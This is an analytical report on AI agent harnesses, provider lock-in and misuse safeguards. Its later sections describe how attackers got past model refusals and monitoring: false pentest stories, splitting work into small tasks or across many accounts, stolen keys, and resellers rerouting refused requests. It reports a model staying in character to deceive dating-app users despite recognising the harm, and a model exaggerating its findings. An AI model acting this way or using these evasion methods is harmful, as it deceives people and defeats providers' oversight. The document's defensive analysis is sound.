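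How much work it takes to rebuild a harness depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to use the provider's model outside its official harness already has a strong model, and for many programming jobs a few hundred lines may be all the harness they need. Replacing the provider's model can take more work, because the replacement is often weaker. Happe and Cito cite earlier findings that extra structure in the harness still helps smaller models on jobs that span several machines, which fits the pattern on Conduit. Specific mismatches between harness and model also matter more than the harness's overall quality. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, apparently in part because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points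 on the hard tasks. Anyone who rebuilds a harness for a new model has to find and fix the mismatches specific to that model.

### When a competitor's harness does better

An outside harness can also outperform the provider's own. In April 2026 the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and in Cursor, a commercial programming tool from another company. Plate (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* that Opus produced working code for 91.1% of tasks in Cursor and 87.2% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 87.2% in Cursor and 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex.

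Those figures were too high for most combinations. The test has 200 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each, an agent must write a missing piece of code without being told that it matters for security. The code counts as secure only if it works and passes hidden security tests. In June, Compagna (2026) explained in *Recall, not reasoning* that agents had often recovered the published fix instead of working one out, mostly by reproducing it from their training data. After Endor Labs discounted these cases, Opus 4.7 fell to 79.9% in Cursor and 76.5% in Claude Code. The table gives the revised scores for every model that the company tested in both Cursor and the model maker's own harness. The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*.

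| Model | Working code: Cursor | Working code: maker's harness | Secure code: Cursor | Secure code: maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 62.6% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 78.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 76.5% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 73.7% | 20.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 59.8% | 29.0% | 19.0% |

The widely quoted gap for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence by itself. Endor Labs ran each combination only once per task, and Plate puts the usual variation between runs at 2 to 3 points. Liu and Han calculate that even with 445 tasks, their benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The 22-point gap for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be noise. Codex had also failed 16 of the same tasks with the earlier GPT-5.4, which suggests the harness is at fault, at least on this kind of task.

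The Fable 5 comparison shows how a harness can lower a model's score. In one task, the model's first draft in Claude Code included a necessary security check. The harness rejected the edit because the model had not yet read the file, and when the model wrote the code again, it left the check out. The comparison was imperfect, however, because Cursor was serving a mixture of two variants of Fable 5 during the test, and some of Claude Code's failures were timeouts.

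Cursor came out ahead with all five models in the table, but it is not better for every model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for 44.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 27.9% in Cursor. Endor Labs also has a reason to stress the harness, since it advertises its own "security harness" below the scores in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. But Liu and Han, who have no such product, found no clear advantage for Claude Code either. A provider therefore can't assume that its own harness gets the most out of its model.

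### What is hard to copy

A provider's clearest advantage is that it can train a model on the tools the model will use. For example, anyone can read the code of OpenAI's Codex harness, but *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes the OpenAI models behind it as trained to summarise a long session and continue in a fresh context. That ability is in the models' weights, which OpenAI keeps private.

Experiments with smaller models show how strongly a model can come to depend on its harness. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters while a second model revised its tools, and removing those tools afterwards lowered its score by up to 7.7 points. *DCAS* (2026) found that scores varied more across harnesses for every model it had fine-tuned than for any model without fine-tuning. Liu and Han report that moving a fine-tuned model to an unfamiliar harness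 lowered its score by up to 29 points.

But this training protects a provider less than it seems to, because API customers receive its benefits with every call if they offer the model tools that resemble the ones it was trained on. The link between model and harness also looks weaker in the large commercial models that Liu and Han tested. Opus 5.5 did about as well in two outside harnesses as in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 21 passes out of 45 in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Training on tools is a serious obstacle when somebody wants to substitute another model, or when the provider refuses to sell the trained model at all.

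Some harness functions also run on the provider's servers, where a packaging mistake on the customer's side cannot expose them. *SWE-Milestone* reports that Claude Code relies on Anthropic's servers to condense long conversations. An outsider can write a substitute for such a service, or use the original if the provider sells it, but cannot inspect how the original works.

Gathering expert knowledge takes longer than writing code. Codex Security, a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, incorporates what OpenAI has learned from its own and its customers' use of its models. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, the tool had scanned more than 30 million commits (recorded changes to code) within months of its March 2026 preview, and human reviewers had confirmed 70,000 of its findings as fixed. A newcomer has no comparable record of which reports were right. But lessons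 are easy to pass on once somebody writes them down. For example, DeepSec's engineered prompt improved the results of all four models that Galea Curmi and Wilde ran with and without it.

Validation is harder to pass on because it takes new work for each target. The Conduit researchers had to add their own review and reproduction steps to DeepSec's. Even Endor Labs, which tests agents professionally, published scores that it later had to cut by as much as 11 points. An attacker needs less validation than a company that sells a security product. The company loses customers over false alarms, while an attacker can discard them and needs only one flaw that works.

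In programming, months of iteration appear to matter least. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its results were within one task of those in the current version. They also cite *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which found that 35 successive releases of one harness did not significantly improve results with the same model but nearly doubled the amount of text processed. No equivalent test exists for long attacks on networks, and AgentFlow's week-long automated search suggests that computing time can replace some of the human effort there.

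## Can a provider confine a model to its own products and chosen customers?

Because outsiders can copy a harness quickly, a provider that wants people to use its own harness has to restrict the model instead. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried delaying API sales, excluding outside harnesses from subscriptions, keeping parts of a job's record unreadable, and cutting off rivals or threatening to. Most of these measures protect revenue better than they prevent misuse, although the companies did not always distinguish these aims when explaining the measures.

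### Keeping a model out of the API

When OpenAI launched deep research in 2025, it did not offer the model through its API, so the Hugging Face team had to run its copy of the harness with a different model.

OpenAI's reason for holding the deep research model back from its API is unclear. The first version of the model's system card, which describes its training, tests and risks, suggested that the reason was OpenAI's research on persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the company then said that it had worded this incorrectly and that its persuasion research was separate from its decision about the API. The current text of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives no reason.

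Persuasion risk would also have been a weak reason to keep the model out of the API. OpenAI rated the risk as medium, and its rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. In the system card, OpenAI described deep research as slow, expensive to run and subject to tight usage limits, and predicted that anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. OpenAI sets those usage limits and could have applied them to the API.

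The card contains better reasons for caution, though OpenAI does not use them to explain why it kept the model out of the API. Several of the product's protections are in its harness, not in the model. Deep research cannot visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, which makes it harder for a malicious web page to trick it into leaking a user's data. Its tool for running Python code has no internet access, and a blocklist adds some protection for personal information. OpenAI runs these tools in ChatGPT and can enforce their limits, but a developer who connected the bare model to other tools could leave the limits out. OpenAI also warns that a different harness might draw more out of the model than its own tests did.

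Later in 2025, OpenAI started selling deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini through the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that developers also got web search, data analysis, code execution and support for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Until then, anyone who wanted OpenAI's trained version had to use ChatGPT, which helped subscriptions but reduced API sales. The delay also kept the model out of harnesses that lacked OpenAI's limits on tools. It is unknown whether the delay prevented any misuse, and the Hugging Face copy offered much of the same ability almost from the start.

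### A one-day delay for GPT-5.5

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex but delayed API access, explicitly citing safety. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says that API deployments "require different safeguards" and that the company was still working on the safety and security requirements with partners and customers. The reason was plausible, since OpenAI rated the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities as high under its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made the model available through the API the next day, with additional safeguards.

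The delay did not confine GPT-5.5 to OpenAI's own harnesses even for that day. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wanted to test it without the hidden instructions that ChatGPT and coding harnesses add to a prompt. He had Claude Code study the public source code of Codex and write a small plugin that sent his prompts to GPT-5.5 through his Codex subscription. The plugin worked on launch day (Willison, 2026, *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*).

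OpenAI appears to have accepted this kind of use. In March, Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote that the company wanted people to use their subscriptions "wherever they like", and his examples included the outside harnesses OpenCode and Pi and even Anthropic's Claude Code. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source harness OpenClaw before joining OpenAI, said the company officially supported it.

The delay could still have had a purpose. A request from Willison's plugin went to OpenAI's servers and came from an identifiable, paying individual. An API account can belong to a company that serves thousands of people OpenAI never deals with, and some API customers have permission to keep their prompts out of its abuse-monitoring logs. The API version of GPT-5.5 also accepts up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, compared with 400,000 in Codex. Any of these differences could justify separate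 safeguards, but none depends on who wrote the harness. A one-day delay was too short to affect revenue much.

### Tying subscriptions to one harness

Anthropic took a stricter view of outside harnesses. Like OpenAI, it charges API customers for the amount of text they process and subscribers a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Willison says the subscriptions are significantly discounted. They are therefore worth most to people who run agents for hours at a time, which a harness such as OpenClaw makes easy.

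When a subscriber signs in, the provider's server issues a sign-in token that the program attaches to its requests. The token identifies the account but not the program, so an outside harness that obtains one can use the subscription as Claude Code would. An API key likewise identifies an account that pays by use.

To enforce a rule about harnesses, the provider has to work out which program is sending each request. It can examine the harness's general instructions and list of tools, which are included in the request and differ from one harness to another. But the customer's computer assembles the request, and anyone can study how Claude Code does it, especially since its source code leaked, so a determined individual may be able to pass for a Claude Code user. A company is unlikely to build a product that depends on imitating Claude Code in breach of Anthropic's terms, so the rule works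 best against developers who operate openly.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic's Pro and Max subscriptions stopped covering outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with Claude but had to pay for that use separately. The Next Web (2026) called the old arrangement a quiet subsidy and reported that some subscribers faced bills up to 50 times as high as before, which would be $1,000 a month for someone on a $20 plan.

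Steinberger called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. By then he was working for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. According to Willison, OpenAI saw an easy way to win goodwill and announced that subscribers could use OpenClaw with their OpenAI subscriptions.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* limits sign-in tokens to ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications. Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys. They may not offer Claude sign-in within their own applications, collect users' tokens or route requests through users' subscriptions. A company may include Claude Code in its own service if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in and pays separately. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice.

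The terms give no safety reason for the rule, and it would be a poor protection against misuse. With an API key, OpenClaw can run the same model with the same tools and no added limits. Separate sign-ins make it easier to trace a request to a person, but a developer with an API key can serve many people from one account. The higher price may deter casual abusers but would hardly stop a serious one, since Claude Opus 4.7 cost only about $21 an hour in the Cochise runs.

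The revenue case is much simpler. A provider can offer a fixed fee only if most subscribers use far less than they could, and Anthropic bases its advertised limits on "ordinary, individual usage". OpenAI's decision also suggests a commercial motive, because the two companies treated the same harness in opposite ways within weeks, although a malicious user could have connected it to either company's models.

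### Records the customer can store but not read

A provider can also take over part of the harness's work for customers who use the API. Codex, as described earlier, resends the whole conversation with every call. But many current models produce reasoning before each answer or tool request, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show developers the raw text of that reasoning. If the harness has no way to send the reasoning back, the model takes its next step without it.

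*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, by Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, explains two ways OpenAI lets a harness carry a model's reasoning from one call to the next. OpenAI can store the conversation and the reasoning on its own servers, so the harness only has to send a reference to them. Or it can give the harness the reasoning in encrypted form to store and send back with the next call. Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning too. OpenAI can also condense a conversation that has grown too long, which developers call compaction, and return the result as another encrypted item.

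| Part of the record | Can the customer store it? | Can the customer read it? | Can another company's model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and tool results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Encrypted compacted conversation | Yes | No | No |
| Conversation stored by the provider | Only a reference to it | Only the visible messages | Only the visible messages |

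These features can make a large difference. Mozilla.ai cites an OpenAI test in which preserving earlier reasoning and switching on compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar interactive environments, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as much output.

Mozilla.ai objects that developers who rely on these features cannot easily leave. A developer who switches to another company's model halfway through a job can give it a plain-text summary of the conclusions, but the new model has to reconstruct the reasoning behind them. The same problem arises when a harness uses one company's model for planning and another's for programming. Providers are also starting to store memories across sessions, which customers may find hard to search, correct or export.

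Mozilla.ai has an interest in making this case, since it is building Otari, an open-source product for developers who want to manage their models and agents independently. Its claim that models often do worse in generic harnesses needs qualifying, because Liu and Han found almost no such effect when they ran Claude Opus 5.5 on software repairs. A model's earlier reasoning may matter more on ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to discover each environment's rules by trial and error and remember them.

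OpenAI keeps one harness function, compaction, to itself, because its server decides what to retain from a long conversation. But outsiders can still use the result, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it tested GPT-6 Astra. A developer who writes a plain-text substitute instead of using OpenAI's features will probably lose some performance on long jobs.

Encrypted records therefore tie customers to the provider's model more than to its harness. This protects revenue, because customers are less likely to leave when a lot of their unfinished work is in a form only OpenAI can read.

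The effect on misuse is small. An attacker with an API account gets the full benefit of the features, and they don't limit the tools. An attacker who splits a job among several providers to hide it may lose some performance at each handover, though a short written summary will often be enough. Someone who uses an open-weight model from the start is unaffected.

### Refusing to supply a rival

Providers can also refuse to let a particular company build on their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is an understandable commercial reason rather than a safety one, since the reports did not make Windsurf's harness any more dangerous.

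OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, the programming tool used in Endor Labs' tests, is harder to classify. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said Cursor would receive no new models before then.

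In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it was pulling its models from Cursor because it "cannot be confident" SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and accused Twitter of breaking its contract after Musk bought it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, another example was xAI's training on the output of OpenAI's models, which Musk admitted.

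The plan would still have let people use OpenAI's models in Cursor's harness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that users could enter their own OpenAI API keys in Cursor and keep using the models for chat and agent tasks, though they would lose them in other features, including autocomplete and cloud agents. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, which OpenAI recommended. Both routes would have made Cursor's users direct customers of OpenAI. OpenAI explained how to keep using its models in Cursor, so it was probably not worried about what people could do with them in that harness.

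Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI, whose models accounted for only about 5% of its model traffic, according to Cursor co-founder Michael Truell. A provider has less power over a harness that works with many models, because the harness's maker can direct users to a competitor's models.

In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, now renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models and their output, and OpenAI also mentioned improvements to its own safeguards.

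Clubic reports that almost nothing is known about these protections and that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. It repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue ahead of its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity. Neither theory has been confirmed. The threat may have helped OpenAI win better contract terms, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether those terms address OpenAI's original complaint.

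### Copying the harness or training on the answers

OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitation may be worse than the original, but its owner can run it without the original provider, whereas someone who copies a harness such as Codex still needs a model to use with it.

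The provider also has more power to prevent distillation, which requires a large supply of answers from its servers. It can look for suspicious patterns and cap the number of requests. Encrypting the raw reasoning also helps, because an imitator then sees only the answers and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

A company like Cursor is a special case because its users' requests and the model's answers pass through its product. Cursor also offers its own models, and if its owner wanted training material, it could save this traffic without sending any unusual requests. Caps on requests, which Shevlane suggested as a control against copying, don't work well against a customer with enormous legitimate traffic. The provider has to rely on a contract, which explains why OpenAI put so much weight on whether SpaceX would honour one.

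Limits on distillation directly protect revenue by stopping competitors from cheaply copying the results of expensive training. There is also a stronger case that they prevent misuse than there is for a ban on outside harnesses, because a successful imitation could reproduce some of a restricted model's abilities without the original provider's monitoring or account checks. But the limits do not affect developers who reach similar abilities through their own training.

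Anthropic at first placed secret limits on Claude Fable 5 users whom it suspected of trying to replicate its technology. In June 2026 it apologised and made the limits visible.

Keeping a restriction secret can help a provider, because users who don't know about it may go on collecting material of little value instead of changing their behaviour or trying another account. But Anthropic was acting on suspicion, so some of the restricted users may have been innocent, and they could not contest a restriction they didn't know about.

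Hidden limits also make outside tests less reliable. A researcher comparing harnesses behaves much like someone trying to copy a model, because both send many similar requests and record every answer and tool call. If the provider secretly limits the researcher's access, the published score will be too low, and the researcher may blame the harness. This is a serious drawback for a provider that wants to know what its model can do when others use it. The limits were also aimed only at people who wanted to build a rival to Fable 5, and a criminal could use the model without copying it.

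## Which safeguards still work when the customer supplies the harness?

Suppose a customer connects a harness like Cochise to a provider's API. After scanning a company's network, the harness sends the model the results, with a request to explain how to take control of one server through a flaw in it. The request can read the same whether the customer is a thief or a consultant the company hired to test its defences.

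The provider has several chances to stop this request or act on it afterwards. Most of these safeguards work the same way with every harness because they run on the provider's servers.

### One request, step by step

The provider's first check, on the account, works with any harness because an API key identifies the paying customer whichever program sends it. The account can also show whether the customer has passed an identity check that unlocks riskier help. Some checks do look at the program. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), an unsigned essay on companies that resell AI access, reports that in January 2026 Anthropic began requiring Claude Code to prove with a digital signature that it was genuine, and that a leak in March briefly let resellers back in. But that check protected subscriptions rather than the API.

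Next, a fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes. The scan results do concern it, so a slower, more thorough model will examine the answer. The harness's author can't skip this step, because the text has to reach the server. Moving the sensitive part out of the user's message shouldn't help either, at least with Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic checks everything that model reads, including files, web results and stored memories.

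The model itself may refuse a harmful request. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. This training is in the weights, so it applies in every harness. But whether the model refuses depends on the text around the request, and in an outside harness the customer writes most of that text. The customer can describe the job as an authorised test and leave out whatever suggests otherwise.

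A classifier that examines the answer is harder to persuade, because it is separate from the model that received the story. In OpenAI's biology tests, experts who kept trying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) could make the model itself fail, but the separate classifier caught the serious cases. In cybersecurity, the slower model compares each answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also blocks large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and help with chaining several flaws into one attack, unless the customer belongs to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Customers would want a good harness for these tasks, and the block applies regardless of who wrote the harness.

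The classifiers can be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. That much work is a real obstacle for a casual abuser but trivial for an intelligence service. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration fault kept the institute from verifying the final version. In separate tests by outside experts, that version blocked every severe jailbreak that the experts had found and OpenAI had verified. This shows that OpenAI can fix known jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that few others remain.

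### After a block

A provider can refuse a blocked request or send it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic usually falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

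The harness matters more here than at the earlier steps. In Anthropic's own applications, the switch to the fallback happens automatically unless the user turns it off. On the API, Anthropic runs the fallback only if the customer enables it in the request. Otherwise the harness receives a refusal labeled with the classifier responsible. The provider decides whether to block a request, but the harness can then stop, try a weaker Claude model or send the same request to another company.

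Labelling refusals helps honest developers find out why their product has stopped working. It also helps less honest developers build harnesses that send refused requests elsewhere. Withholding the label would only slightly inconvenience the less honest developers, since a harness can usually detect a refusal without it.

The provider can review the account later, whatever happened to the request. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It can then monitor the account more closely, tighten the blocking, invite the customer to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. This requires records but not control of the harness, and it works best when each account corresponds to one person.

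An API account often serves many people. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 system card on 24 April 2026, the day the model reached the API, to cover the safeguards for API customers. A company with many users can attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole company. The identifier is optional, though, and the customer's software supplies it, so a company that wants to hide its users can leave it out.

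OpenAI also made arrangements with customers who do a lot of security work or serve programmers. It either keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk or exchanges threat information with the customer. These measures fit the most plausible reason for the one-day delay in API sales. They mostly help OpenAI identify who is behind a request and do not restrict the customer's choice of tools.

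One safeguard is partly under the customer's control. OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to ask for confirmation before risky actions when it operates a computer, and API developers can customise when it asks. OpenAI keeps its own rules for high-risk actions. But the reply comes back through the customer's harness, and OpenAI can't tell whether a person gave it.

### What the provider cannot find out

The provider can inspect whatever the harness sends. The harness has to send a lot, because a model can't find a flaw in code it hasn't received or sort stolen emails without reading them. But once the model has written a harmful command, the provider can only withhold the next answer, and by then the command may have done its damage. The provider also can't verify whether the company in the opening example agreed to the scan.

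Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an example from outside cybersecurity. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed that the user believed the character was real and was paying to talk to it. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

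Providers sometimes detect a scheme before anyone else. Anthropic found several online propaganda campaigns while their operators were still choosing targets and writing material. After the posts were published, Anthropic needed outside research and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone had read them.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

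Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, a first-party harness. Claude Code ran the model, while the framework divided the attack into small tasks, tracked progress and collected the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

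Using Claude Code did not make the operation safer for its victims. The program's permission settings protect the user from an agent's mistakes, and here the user was the attacker. The attacker's false story got past Claude's trained refusals, and splitting the work into small tasks hid its malicious purpose from Claude.

Anthropic says the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human operator could match. The traffic also contained far more input data than output text, which Anthropic took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cybersecurity classifiers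 and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The provider's defences were therefore much better at detecting the campaign than at preventing it. Detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already breached, though it may have spared others. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it reacted. Claude's unreliability also hindered the attackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. That unreliability is a weakness of the model rather than a safeguard, and providers will tend to remove it as they improve their models.

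The account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company uses the case to argue that defenders should adopt AI too. But it had little commercial reason to invent a story in which its own product helped a foreign state break into companies and government agencies.

Later data suggest that GTG-1002's choice of harness did not make it unusual among the attackers Anthropic has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. Risk scores were statistically indistinguishable between accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how its framework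 linked those techniques into one mostly automatic operation.

These results weaken the case for forcing everyone to use the provider's own harness. However, they don't show how common misuse through outside harnesses is, because they cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Misuse through a customer whose requests Anthropic doesn't store is less likely to appear in them.

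Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now tries to prevent prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, by blocking it request by request on its most capable models. They also report that Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous operations, in which the sequence of actions may reveal more than any single action. These signals should make detection faster.

### Stolen keys and faster attacks

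By 2026, less well-funded attackers had adopted the same way of working. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers wrote their own frameworks, and others downloaded similar public ones. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia automated much of its work through custom instructions for Claude Code, and targeted more than 20 organisations.

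Several attackers got past the account check by stealing API keys from Anthropic's customers. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, used stolen keys for a month against European political parties, media, think-tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the legitimate customers, who also paid for the computing. Disabling a stolen key stops the thief but may also interrupt the customer's product.

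Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In one intrusion, they went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that takes weeks to notice a stolen key can still limit the number of victims, but it will be too late to protect the first ones.

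Another criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into exposing the vendor's keys to several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed to reach it. Anthropic says the thefts affected its customers' systems, not its own.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the more powerful Mythos models in these operations, except in one case of distillation. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos, and the older models were evidently good enough for many attacks.

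One biology case is more direct evidence that a block can reduce the help a user gets. A researcher in a region that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks using Claude to plan potentially dangerous work on bird flu. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards didn't stop the researcher from using Claude, but by Anthropic's estimate they made it much less useful.

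### Dividing the work

An agent makes many requests, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice misuse. If every request has an independent chance p of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a job takes 3,000 requests and p is one in a thousand. The table uses these invented figures to show the effect of spreading the job over several accounts.

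| Accounts | Requests per account | Chance that a given account gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 30 | 3% |

The provider should expect about three flags in every row. With a single account, all three fall on the same customer, which is a good reason to investigate. With 100 accounts, they will probably fall on three accounts that look like separate customers. One flag per account is weaker evidence, because honest security researchers set off flags too, so the provider has to discover that the accounts belong together.

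Even when the customer supplies the harness, a provider can sometimes link that customer to accounts it has already banned. Anthropic found that one reseller logged in from the same internet addresses as a group of fraudulent accounts it had banned. But a determined organisation can easily open new accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, and says Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first.

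More capable models can also make detection harder. OpenAI tests how consistently its models succeed at attacks, partly because attacks by a model that rarely fails may escape systems that look for many attempts. In the example above, a job that takes 300 requests instead of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of raising any flag, even if every request comes from one account. A better outside harness could have the same effect by wasting fewer requests.

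If someone splits a job among several providers, those companies can reconstruct the full record only by sharing information. Anthropic told other AI companies what it had found about the dating apps, which used other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures.

### Resellers and missing records

A reseller forwards the user's request to the provider through its own account and returns the answer. The provider can still read the text and run its classifiers, but it sees the reseller's account, not the user's. Some resellers are authorized and pass on the information the provider needs. Others exist to serve people the provider has excluded.

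In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations and sent their requests through a service with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep the text. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead.

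The classifier worked on the original request, but the other defences were less effective. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-data-retention agreements. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

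In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one reseller's account. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the research had legitimate uses and focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic concludes from such cases that classifiers can't reliably separate good from bad purposes in advanced biology, and that a provider also needs to know who its users are and keep some record of what they do. The company has an interest in that conclusion because its retention rule upset customers, but the cases support it.

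Classifiers still work under zero data retention because they can examine text as it passes through the server. Zero data retention mainly removes later review, which needs stored text. In one such review, Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

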